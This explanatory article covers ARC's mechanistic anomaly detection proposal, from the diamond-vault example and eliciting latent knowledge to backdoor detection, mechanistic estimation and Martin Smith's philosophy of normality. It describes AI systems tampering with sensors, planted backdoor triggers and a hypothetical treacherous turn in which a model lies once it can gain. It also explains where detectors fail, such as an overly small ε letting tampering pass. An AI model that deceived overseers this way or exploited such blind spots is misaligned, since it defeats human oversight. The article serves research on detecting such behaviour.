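# Mechanistic anomaly detection and the "normal reasons" criterion

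## Background: tampered sensors and the idea of a normal reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way of overseeing an AI system by checking how it arrived at an output. Overseers first collect cases in which they are confident the system behaved well. They then flag any later output that the system produced by a different mechanism, even if the output looks fine. The proposal comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Paul Christiano set it out in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, reporting joint work with Mark Xu.

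Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault. Several cameras watch the diamond, and an AI model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. Suppose the model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond undisturbed. This could be because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will take it and either feed the cameras a false image or leave a good fake behind. The owner wants to tell these futures apart but has only the predicted picture to go on.

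The vault first appeared a year earlier, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), where the predictor is part of the security system. This "SmartVault" has many sensors and actuators. A search procedure goes through possible action sequences, gets a predicted video for each, and carries out a sequence whose video looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Because the search ranks plans by their videos, a plan that doctors the camera can score as well as one that guards the diamond. Sensor tampering here means making measurements look good without making the measured thing good, and either a robber or the AI system itself can do it.

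More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, partly because extra sensors may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan. They also thought it would be dangerous if people had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

### Why the output cannot settle the matter

The predictor in the example is a neural network, a very large mathematical function made up of layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that determine what the function computes. The largest networks have trillions of weights, which stay fixed after training. The predictor's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while turning an input into an output, so they change with every input. Training sets the weights by a procedure called gradient descent. A program runs the network on many examples, measures the error with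 a score called the loss, nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this a huge number of times.

Nobody writes the resulting computation by hand, and people can rarely work it out from the weights afterwards. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, calls a current language model "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". Researchers can test such a model on thousands of mathematics problems and count how many it solves, but they cannot yet predict that number by analysing how the model works.

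Training pushed the predictor to match whatever the vault's cameras record, and a well-doctored camera records a diamond. An accurate predictor therefore produces the same pixels whether the diamond is safe or gone, and studying the pixels more closely will not separate the two cases. The activations are more promising, because the network can only predict what a doctored camera will show if some part of its computation reflects the doctoring. The network probably already represents whether the diamond is still there, but in a form the owner cannot read.

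Christiano and colleagues gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) to the problem of training an AI to report what it knows about events that people cannot observe. As a rough working definition, they said that a network knows a fact if some feature of its computation tracks the fact and the network performs better because of it.

The obvious approach is to give the network a second output, a "reporter", which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Overseers train the reporter on easy cases, in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will keep answering correctly in hard ones. But two different reporters pass this training. A direct translator converts the network's own picture of the situation into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers on the easy cases,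 so they have the same loss, and nothing evident in training favors one over the other. They disagree when a theft is too clever for any human viewer to notice, which is when the owner needs the reporter. If the people who label the easy cases sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator, because it reproduces the mistakes.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one example, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the training does not determine whether the AI learns to report which code is correct or what the engineer would think. The two differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. More generally, if the evaluator never errs in training but would err in some situation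 outside it, a training method that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training may produce a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent becomes such a simulator.

The theorem shows that training is not guaranteed to produce an honest reporter, but it does not establish that honest reporters are rare or how often training would find one. It also concerns only feedback that depends solely on an agent's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on a network's internals for further work. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses evidence from those internals, so the theorem does not rule it out.

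### The criterion

ARC proposes to stop asking the network questions and instead flag an output if the mechanism that produced it differs from the mechanism that explains the same behaviour on trusted data. Trusted data are cases in which overseers are confident that the model behaved well and nobody tampered with anything. The normal reason is the mechanism that explains the model's behaviour on those cases. ARC writes π for the explanation, in terms of weights and inputs, of why the model shows some regularity. The formal test measures how far π accounts for a new output, and people need not be able to understand π.

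In the vault, the regularity is that the diamond keeps appearing on camera. Christiano supposes that the normal reason is roughly that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the image is stable too. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image stays the same because the robber noted how the diamond looked and made something that reflects light in the same way. The stable arrangement of atoms no longer explains the image. Christiano thinks the reason would be abnormal even if the replica were perfect down to the last atom. Atoms ordinarily stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but here someone engineered a huge disturbance to leave no trace.

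He also suggests that if an action leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, one could plausibly define that action as not stealing it. This definition is bold, and it depends heavily on how much detail the normal reason contains. If the reason were only that the cameras receive light from a diamond-shaped object, swapping the diamond for the replica would count as not stealing it.

An early form of the idea appears in the 2021 report, where Christiano and colleagues wanted to separate the "expected" causal history of an observation from every other history that would look the same. They imagined someone replacing a chair with an identical one. An AI that describes the world in terms of physical fields might have no concept of a chair, but it would still be plainly wrong to report that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. They did not require the AI to describe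 the swap, which might involve technology that no human understands. The AI could answer "it just happened by chance", as long as that ruled out the ordinary explanation. Similarly, the 2022 proposal requires an overseer to recognise a departure from the normal reason, but not to understand what replaced it.

### Odd inputs, odd outputs and odd mechanisms

Ordinary anomaly detection works without a definition of what is bad. Xu illustrated this in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023) with the example of a factory that makes widgets. The managers may be unable to say what a bad widget is, but they know that the average widget is good. They measure each widget and hold back any that is several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. ARC wants to do the same for an AI system's reasoning, because some bad outcomes don't show up in any measurement that people can make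 of the results.

Looking for unusual processing gives different results from looking for unusual inputs or outputs. A model that has learned to add may receive numbers larger than any in its training data, but if it adds them by the same procedure as before, Xu would not want a flag. A model may also process an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way. The output can look completely ordinary even when the processing is unusual, as with the doctored picture of the diamond.

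A backdoor is the clearest case of extraordinary handling. Someone plants a behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small pattern of pixels. On all other inputs the model performs as it should. Christiano recommended backdoors as a test bed for the proposal because they put two clearly different mechanisms into one model, and the experimenter knows which of them was at work. The detector receives the input that contains the trigger and only has to flag it as an attack. He expected that to be far easier than inspecting a model to work out whether it has a backdoor.

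ARC's larger concern is the treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well until it can gain by not doing so, even if nobody has planted anything in it. Christiano imagines a network trained to predict videos whose computation selects whichever output leads to the most paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because an inaccurate network would not survive. After release, it continues to predict accurately until a false prediction might help a robot rebellion and lead to more paperclips, and then it makes that false prediction. The hope is that its earlier outputs varied with its beliefs about the videos, while the false one varied with its strategy, and that a detector could register the difference. Overseers could then shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. Christiano concedes that this would not be enough if a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe,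 or if people could not judge the flagged case even with time to study it.

Xu told Filan that he hoped sensor tampering and treacherous turns were more alike than researchers had assumed, since in both the AI no longer chooses its actions by the mechanism it used in training. He left open whether a changed mechanism is easier to detect than deception itself.

### What "normal" might mean

The proposal rests on the word "normal", and the word has several respectable meanings. Consider a heart that pumps badly.

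We might call a heart abnormal because most hearts pump better. This uses a statistical norm, where "normal" means frequent or typical in some population.

One may call a heart abnormal if it does not pump, because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping blood. This is a selected-effect norm, the kind of standard that the philosophers Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander made central to the theory of biological function.

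One can also call a body abnormal because the usual explanation of how blood circulates no longer covers it. Under this explanatory norm, a case is normal if a given explanation covers it, however rare the case is.

ARC's criterion can support each reading of "normal", because the trusted data are a population, training is a process of selection, and π is an explanation. The readings can disagree about a given output, so anyone deciding whether to act on a flag has to know which one the detector uses. This raises the questions of what kind of norm the criterion is and whether it has the problems philosophers have found in norms of that kind.

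### Where the proposal stands

No formal definition has settled that question yet. When Christiano published the proposal, ARC was "focusing almost entirely on this approach". About a third of its research went into defining precisely what an explanation is, and another third into using explanations to detect anomalies. He said that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of explanation.

By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had shifted its emphasis away from mechanistic anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by ARC researcher Mike Winer, lists five ingredients of ARC's plan. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the fifth and the only one marked optional. Winer, who stresses that he speaks only for himself, writes that ARC now works mainly on estimating from a network's weights how it will behave, including how often it would fail catastrophically, without waiting for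 a failure to appear in tests. He thinks that anomaly detection, if it worked, would solve both deceptive behaviour and the gaming of rewards. But he also writes that nobody has managed to state this hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he could not begin to say how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner".

Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, gives a milder account. He still believes that explanations would let developers train models based on why their results look good. He says ARC has spent little time on this lately because the bottleneck is finding explanations at all. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, someone replying on ARC's behalf admits that it cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks. ARC therefore seems to have postponed the idea rather than rejected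 it, although Winer's remarks suggest that the idea was never precise enough to evaluate.

Other researchers have built detectors without a theory of explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on the internal features of language models to flag cases that differ substantially from those in the training environment. The detectors discriminated well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the technique might already be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes use would probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

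## How the test works in principle

ARC states the test in general terms using a function f, which runs the AI model on an input and turns one property of the output into a number. For example, f could be 1 if the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe and 0 if it does not. Overseers have trusted data D, on which f varies around its average, E[f]. For a new input x*, ARC wants to know how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from something new.

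Suppose a toy network computes f = 3a + 5b, where a and b are two quantities inside the network. On the trusted data D, a ranges from −2 to 2 and averages 0. The quantity b responds only to a backdoor trigger, which never occurs in D, so it stays at 0. All the variation in f on D therefore comes from a, and f ranges from −6 to 6 with an average of 0. If a new input x* contains the trigger, with a = 0 and b = 1, the output is 5. This is within the usual range, but the test should flag it because the normal reason, variation in a, accounts for none of it. If instead a = 4 and b = 0, the output is 12, twice the maximum on D, but the test should let it pass because the normal reason accounts for all of it.

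Nobody can read such a formula directly from a real network. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into three tasks: define formally what an explanation is, find explanations specific enough to separate real safety from tampering, and check whether a given explanation accounts for a particular output. Christiano thought finding explanations was the main technical risk, because he had no simple account of why it should be feasible.

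### Two candidates for an explanation

Christiano wants a kind of explanation that is weaker than a mathematical proof. If the predictor works like a detailed physical simulation, he does not expect anyone to prove from its weights that a diamond present now will probably be present a moment later. He named two candidates for the weaker explanation.

ARC's own candidate is the heuristic argument, an estimate that treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out how they are related. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. Primes become rarer at a known rate, and if whether a number is prime had no bearing on whether the number two above it is prime, there would be infinitely many such pairs. Winer uses this as an example of an argument that gives a reason to expect something without proving it. A further consideration can always overturn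 the estimate.

The vault's regularity is a pattern across millions of pixels, but two are enough to show the method. Call them A and B, and suppose each is bright in half of the pictures. How often are both bright? With no other information, a heuristic argument presumes independence and multiplies: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Then someone inspects the network and points out that both pixels copy the same internal bit. The general formula for the average of a product is

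E[AB] = E[A] × E[B] + Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far A and B rise and fall together. For two copies of one fair bit it is 0.25. The corrected estimate is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is the true frequency.

In this case, the explanation π for why the pixels agree so often is that both are copied from a shared bit. On a new picture, both pixels might be bright although the shared bit is off, because two other parts of the network switched them on separately. The copying would then not explain why they agree, even though the pixels look as they usually do.

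A real π would contain an enormous number of such connections. For a network the size of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, ARC would accept an explanation containing as many numbers, even for a behaviour as simple as the words "happy" and "smile" tending to occur together. No person could read an explanation that long, but ARC hoped a program could build it up alongside the network during training, using a similar amount of computation.

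Christiano raised a problem with the idea that an explanation need never be larger than the thing it explains. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a fixed rule that takes perhaps 200 bits to describe. But explaining why two distant cells tend to switch on one after the other may involve a particular moving pattern of 250 cells. He answered that such a pattern can produce a noticeable correlation only if it often arises by chance, in which case a search that used as much computing power as the simulation would also find it. He thought it plausible that this holds in general, but had no strong argument for it.

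Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, developed the other candidate, causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by experiment. The researcher first specifies which parts of the network matter and what information each one carries, which implies that some activations should be interchangeable. Suppose someone explains a language model's use of question marks by pointing to one component that records whether a sentence begins with a question word. If the explanation is right, replacing the component's activations on "Who opened the vault" with its activations on "Where is the diamond" should not affect whether the model uses a question mark. The experimenter makes random swaps of this kind wherever the explanation permits them, then runs the network with the swapped activations. The explanation has captured what matters if the network performs about as well as before, whereas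 a large drop in performance means it has left something out.

Overseers could detect anomalies by scrubbing the network according to an explanation that works on D, then running the scrubbed network on x*. If the original network produces a good-looking output and the scrubbed one does not, the explanation does not cover that case.

Causal scrubbing can give bad explanations high scores. An explanation may leave out one part of the network that helps performance and another that hurts it, so that the two omissions cancel out. It may also treat related errors as unrelated, which reduces their combined effect. Most seriously, it can introduce correct answers undetected.

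Redwood's researchers illustrated the smuggling with a game in which a model must say whether a logical formula has a solution, or abstain. Half of the formulas have one. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one earns 1. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Abstaining always earns 0. The model cannot solve the formulas, so it guesses in easy rounds and abstains in hard ones. Suppose an experimenter tests the false explanation that the model answers correctly in hard rounds. The method lets the experimenter replace a hard round with any round that should have the same output according to this explanation, including an easy round in which the model happened to guess right. If half of the replacements are of this kind, the scrubbed model averages 5 points in hard rounds, while the real one gets 0. This surplus could offset many other errors in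 the explanation. In an anomaly detector, such an explanation might appear to account for a good output no matter how the model produced it.

Christiano expected the two approaches to run into similar difficulties. ARC has worked on heuristic arguments, which fit the rest of its procedure better.

### Which reasons to trust

If overseers obtain a satisfactory π, it will probably combine many reasons, because a trained network is more likely to be a collection of rules of thumb than a clean simulation. One of those reasons may be tampering. Nobody tampered with anything in D, but the model may still assign tampering a small probability there, so a full explanation of why the diamond tends to appear safe would include it.

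The overseers cannot tell which parts of π are bad. But they know how carefully they assembled D, so they may be confident that the bad reasons together account for less than some small share of the behaviour, which ARC calls ε. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the effect on D. Given x*, the detector checks every plausibly good set and takes the smallest fraction of the effect that any of them explains. If any plausibly good set fails to explain why the diamond appears safe, the detector treats the reason as abnormal.

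Suppose the diamond appears safe for one of four reasons. In 70% of these cases, nobody enters the vault. In 25%, a guard walks past the diamond. In 4.95%, a cleaner dusts it and puts it back. The remaining 0.05% is tampering. The overseers do not know these labels or which reason is the bad one, but they set ε at 0.001, above the true share of tampering. A plausibly good set must then explain at least 0.999 of the effect.

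| Reason left out | Share of the reason | Share still explained | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | Yes |
| Nobody enters | 0.70 | 0.30 | No |
| A guard walks past | 0.25 | 0.75 | No |
| A cleaner dusts the diamond | 0.0495 | 0.9505 | No |
| Tampering | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | Yes |

Tampering is the only reason that a plausibly good set can leave out. If x* is a picture of a cleaner at work, every plausibly good set contains the reason for it, so the score is 1 and the detector lets it pass. If x* is the result of tampering, the set without tampering explains none of it, so the score is 0 and the detector flags it without needing a definition of tampering.

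The result depends heavily on ε. If the overseers had been overconfident about their data and chosen 0.0003, a plausibly good set would have had to explain 0.9997 of the effect. No such set could have left out tampering, so the detector would have accepted a tampered picture as normal.

The rule also depends on how finely the network divides its work. Suppose the pictures and the behaviour of the people in the vault stay the same, but the network has learned 99 separate rules of thumb, one for each cleaner's routine, instead of a general way of handling cleaners. Together they account for 0.0495 of the effect, or 0.0005 each. With ε back at 0.001, any one of them can be left out, just as tampering can, so the detector flags every picture with a cleaner in it. In 10,000 cases like those in D, it raised 5 flags before, all for tampering. Now it raises 500, of which 495 are false positives.

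Christiano gives a more extreme example, with a billion equally important kinds of object permanence and an ε of one in a billion. He considers such false positives "quantitatively mild and extremely manageable". One remedy is to make ε smaller. If better data cut the share of tampering to 0.0001, the overseers could set ε at 0.0003, and each cleaner's routine would again be too large to leave out. He also suggests asking the AI for a range of plans whose reasons occur about as often as they do on D, so that the plans don't all depend on one rare but harmless reason. A smaller ε works only if every harmless reason is more common than all the bad ones together, and overseers have no evident way to confirm this when they cannot read π. His optimism therefore seems to rest on a guess about how computation is divided up inside networks.

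He thinks false positives from new kinds of good behaviour, such as a clever defence against a robber, are much more severe. He has proposed using two sensors to avoid them.

### Dropping terms, not cases

In the general version of the rule, the detector chooses among sub-explanations, each of which keeps some of the mechanisms in π and ignores others. ARC says that the approach depends crucially on which sub-explanations the detector may choose. Choosing one has to resemble picking terms from a sum, rather than training a classifier that can label individual cases good or bad arbitrarily.

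To see why, suppose that D has a million equally likely cases and that any way of sorting them is allowed. Let x* be an ordinary picture from D. A "reason" that covers every case except x* would explain 0.999999 of the effect, which is easily enough to be plausibly good, but it would explain nothing about x*. The same is true for every other picture, so the detector would flag all of them. In the example with the cleaners, the rule worked at first because leaving out one picture meant leaving out the whole mechanism behind it, and with it 4.95% of the effect.

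Heuristic arguments seem well suited to this requirement because their estimates are often sums. With the two pixels, 0.25 came from the separate averages and 0.25 from the shared bit, so dropping the second term halves the estimate on every picture. But a network computes with products, thresholds and many layers, and the reasons for its output overlap. Christiano acknowledges that real explanations will not separate as neatly as shares that add up to 1. In 2022, ARC was working on detecting backdoors in the special case where a simple heuristic argument, based on means and covariances, already predicts how much a model's output varies on D.

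A general method would have to define how much each mechanism in an arbitrary network contributes to a particular output. ARC has not published such a definition. Winer found in 2026 that the test lacked a well-defined conjecture, and it still lacks one.

### Mechanistic estimation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made more progress on explaining average behaviour than on other parts of the problem. The goal of its *Competing with sampling*, published in November 2025, is to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs.

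Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who understands the network well enough to know that the conditions are independent can multiply these probabilities to get the probability that all three hold, 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three probabilities takes about three million samples, while seeing a catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

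ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that understanding a network always makes it possible to estimate its average output at least as well as sampling does. If one runs a network on N random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. Under the conjecture, every type of network has a "mechanistic" estimator G that can match this error for every setting of the weights. For each setting, there is an explanation π, at most roughly the size of the weights, such that G, given the weights and π, achieves this in about the time that N runs would take.

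This has a loophole, since π could simply contain the right answer. ARC closes it by dividing the input into two parts. The first part, c, acts as a randomly chosen question about the network, and G must estimate the average output over the second part for that c. A short π cannot contain the answers to every possible question, so it has to describe the network's structure.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Informally, G should deduce its estimate from the structure of the network, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but G then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it would change its estimate only for the 100 inputs it checked and keep 0 as the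 average for the rest. Even if the network always outputs 1, G may give 1 as its estimate only once π explains why.

This caution connects the estimates with anomaly detection. A model that behaves well until a treacherous turn will pass any number of random tests. Averaging the results doesn't reveal the reasons for the model's behavior, which a mechanistic estimate has to find.

ARC applies the restriction only to the model, not to the world. Winer points out that no analysis of weights could reveal how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to count these requests. He considers this safe because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the facts of nature that way.

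The main result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron with random weights over random inputs, without running the network. In a multilayer perceptron, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works out, one layer at a time, the approximate means and covariances of the activations, along with higher-order measures of how several activations vary together. The formula for the two pixels is the simplest case of this mathematics.

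Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough error target, the method matches the accuracy of sampling with less computation, by a factor of about the network's width (the number of units per layer). The proof covers networks whose units compute polynomials. In experiments with a more common type of unit and a width of 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, its most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

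The method of Wu and colleagues did especially well on rare events. With roughly the computing power needed for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695. Their method estimated probabilities 100 times smaller with a relative error under 30%. They also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

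We can conclude little from these results yet about the trained networks ARC wants to explain. A random network has no learned reasons, so its π can be empty. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimator as training changes the network, which he expects to be much harder. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part, but they leave this for later work.

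Even the base case is unfinished, because the methods break down as networks get deeper, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The center opened this public contest in June 2026 to find better algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The second phase used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep and had a deadline of 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

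Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that ARC had also tried to do without the informal word "mechanistic". The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. They had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better than sampling, enough to keep the corresponding sum finite. If so, researchers could have had AI systems search for estimators with this purely formal property, in the hope that they would turn out to be mechanistic.

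ARC found estimators with the property for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. Then, after about six months of work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the general conjecture. ARC verified the counterexample with the proof checker Lean and considers the main conjecture very likely false. The property was also an imperfect stand-in for being mechanistic, since some refined forms of sampling have it but aren't mechanistic.

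The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues say it only slightly lowers their confidence in it. They are now less hopeful about finding a simple formal substitute for the principle. For now, ARC's researchers use their own judgement to decide which estimators count as mechanistic.

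## Statistical and explanatory senses of normal

Under ARC's criterion, whether an input is anomalous depends on the mechanism the model uses to process it, not on how rare the input is. A rare input can therefore count as normal if the mechanism is familiar, and a common input can be anomalous if the mechanism is not.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe an image classifier that can answer "airplane" because of an airplane's features or because of a checkerboard pattern that an attacker has made into a trigger. They formally define the task as determining whether the mechanism behind an output also operates in the trusted data, without reference to how often it does.

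| | Same mechanism as on trusted data | Different mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Typical input | A model adds two everyday numbers by the procedure it has learned. Pass. | An ordinary-looking input sets off a backdoor. Flag. |
| Atypical input | The model adds numbers larger than any it has seen, by the same procedure. Pass. | A model that writes news reports meets an unprecedented event and starts making things up. Flag. |

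A detector of unusual inputs would flag the bottom row, while ARC wants to flag the right-hand column.

The verdict in Xu's addition example depends on what the model has learned. If it adds three-digit numbers one column at a time, carrying as it goes, it can add nine-digit numbers by steps it has performed many times before. If it has instead memorised a table of small sums, it must handle the large numbers in some other way, so a flag would be correct.

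Xu told Filan that almost every input is new in some respect, and that models handle this by applying forms of reasoning that are valid across many cases. He hopes these forms of reasoning will turn out to be the mechanisms. His AI journalist might have to cover a coup that its leader calls off after a day, unlike anything in its training. The detector should pass the journalist if it describes what its cameras show, as it always has, and flag it if it switches to inventing a story or pretending that the coup never happened.

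*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game that is a formal counterpart to the top right cell. An attacker picks a function and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker produces an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of the distribution. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. Both inputs come from the same distribution, so a defender who looks only at the input can do no better than guess at random.

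Rarity can still be evidence that a mechanism has changed. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) study data from processes such as industrial plants and define a mechanistic anomaly as a case in which something has replaced the usual causal process. They point out that even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, because the unchanged process occasionally produces a very unlikely value. Suppose a fault has replaced the process in 100 of a million pressure readings, and half of those 100 are extreme. If the healthy process gives an extreme reading once in 10,000 cases, it adds about 100 more, so about two thirds of the extreme readings have a normal cause.

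### Smith's account: what would need explaining

In *What Else Justification Could Be*, the philosopher Martin Smith (2010) developed a sense of "normal" that does not depend on frequency. He asked when evidence justifies a belief, and argued that high probability is not enough.

Suppose you hold one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets, so the probability that it will lose is 99.9999%. If it wins, you will be surprised, but the result will need no special explanation, because all the tickets were "on an explanatory par". Now suppose that Bruce looks at a computer screen and sees a blue background. He is more likely to be wrong that the screen is blue than you are to be wrong that your ticket will lose, since people do hallucinate or misjudge colours in odd lighting. But if Bruce is wrong, something must have caused the mistake. Smith concludes that Bruce may simply believe that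 the screen is blue, whereas you may believe only that your ticket will very probably lose.

On Smith's account, an event is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation, whatever its probability. Littlejohn (2020), in *Justification knowledge and normality*, also reads Smith as defining normality by explanation rather than statistical frequency. A lottery win is improbable but normal, and an abnormal event can be common. Smith imagines Tim, who would always be home by six if roadworks did not delay him day after day. In one sense, Tim is normally home by six even if he is late most evenings, because each late arrival has an independent cause that interferes with the default.

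Smith's book *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016) applies the distinction to legal evidence. A hundred people attend a concert for which the organisers sold one ticket, so 99 of them are gatecrashers. Joe was there, which makes it 99% likely that he gatecrashed, yet courts in many countries would not find against him on that basis. They could do so if a witness testified that she saw him climb the fence, although witnesses are plausibly wrong more than one time in a hundred. If her testimony is false, she must have lied or misperceived something, but Joe could be the one person who bought a ticket without anything unusual having happened.

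The vault's owner is in much the same position as Bruce. If the camera shows a diamond and the vault is empty, there has to be some explanation, such as a doctored feed or a fake on the pedestal, whether robbers tamper with the camera once in ten years or every night. Smith's and ARC's notions of normal agree here, and neither depends on how many thefts there have been.

Christiano's and Smith's accounts treat coincidences differently. In a test problem from the Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal, a program turns a string of 10,000 bits into a picture made of lines, circles and squares, and a network learns to report a square near the centre. Usually it does so because the program has drawn a square, but occasionally four unrelated lines happen to fall in the right places. Christiano wants a detector to tell these cases apart, so the four lines count as a different reason for the report,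 one that the usual explanation doesn't cover. On Smith's account, the four lines seem to need no special explanation, much like a winning lottery ticket, because nothing interfered with the program and every other arrangement of the lines was just as possible.

ARC also holds that very improbable behavior needs an explanation, whereas Smith holds that improbability alone does not create that need. Winer's overview for ARC describes a "No-Coincidence Principle": if a network does something that a simple heuristic estimate would make very unlikely, there must be a structural reason. Xu applies this to ordinary pictures of the diamond. A million pixels would never form a diamond by chance, so the pattern needs an explanation, and the normal reason provides it. The difference between ARC and Smith may be smaller than it looks, since Smith admits in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* that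 random processes can produce striking outcomes, and that what to believe about them is a puzzle with no obvious solution.

The two notions also have different uses. Smith uses his to identify which possibilities people may ignore, including abnormal ones. In one of his cases, Bob has won a lottery, but the announcer hallucinates and reads out a different number, so Bob throws his ticket away. Smith thinks this is perfectly reasonable. An overseer who reasonably ignored the possibility of a doctored camera could still lose the diamond, so ARC's detector is supposed to look for the kind of abnormal possibility that Smith lets Bob ignore.

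Smith's account therefore fits ARC's criterion in one important respect. Both treat normality as a matter of explanation, so what is normal need not be what is frequent. But Smith's account does not supply the definition of explanation that ARC lacks. Smith says he is not offering a full theory of explanation, and some of his verdicts depend on how we happen to think about a process. For example, he treats a fatal heart attack in an apparently healthy person as abnormal because we do not usually regard health as a lottery, though he allows that a pessimist might.

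### Where frequency comes back in

ARC can follow Smith's account only in part, because the normal reason has to account for nearly everything the model did on the trusted cases. If Tim were late because of roadworks on most days in the trusted data, an explanation that left out the roadworks would leave most of the data unexplained, and ARC could not use it.

Xu suggests explaining 99.9% of the variation in the model's behaviour. Suppose a camera and a scale both register a diamond, nearly always because a diamond is there, but in one case in a thousand because random noise sets off both at once. Assuming that this never happens loses only a thousandth of the explanation of the trusted data, but it loses the whole explanation of a new case in which noise does set off both sensors. Xu takes a large loss on one case, when the average loss is tiny, as a sign that the reason is different in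 that case.

The allowance for bad reasons, ε, is also a probability, and a rule based on it cannot distinguish abnormal events from those that are merely improbable. In Christiano's example of a billion equally common kinds of object permanence, each kind resembles a ticket in Smith's lottery and needs no more explanation than the others, yet the detector flags them as it would flag tampering. Christiano counts these flags as false positives, so his intended criterion agrees with Smith's in this case, but the procedure for applying it gives a different result.

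### The one-in-a-million argument

Frequency matters most for the guarantee that Xu hopes to give. He considers cases drawn independently from the same distribution as the trusted ones (independent and identically distributed, or IID). Overseers whitelist every mechanism that occurs in the trusted data, and the detector flags everything else.

Suppose the AI behaved well in all of a million trusted cases. If it misbehaved at random three times in a million, the chance of a clean record would be about e⁻³, or 5%, so the record is good evidence that the AI misbehaves less often than that. But it is almost no evidence that the AI isn't the kind Xu has in mind, which misbehaves once in a billion cases. The white list is meant to catch this kind of AI. When the AI misbehaves by a mechanism that never occurred in the million cases, the detector flags the output, however rare the event was.

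The detector will also flag some harmless outputs, because they too use unseen mechanisms. Xu estimates that this happens about once in a million cases, because a harmless mechanism that was much more common would already be on the list. If the new case is pooled with the million old ones, then under the IID assumption each of the 1,000,001 cases is equally likely to be the new one. The detector flags the new case only if no other case in the pool uses its mechanism. If exactly one case in the pool has a mechanism that no other case uses, the chance that it is the new case is 1 in 1,000,001.

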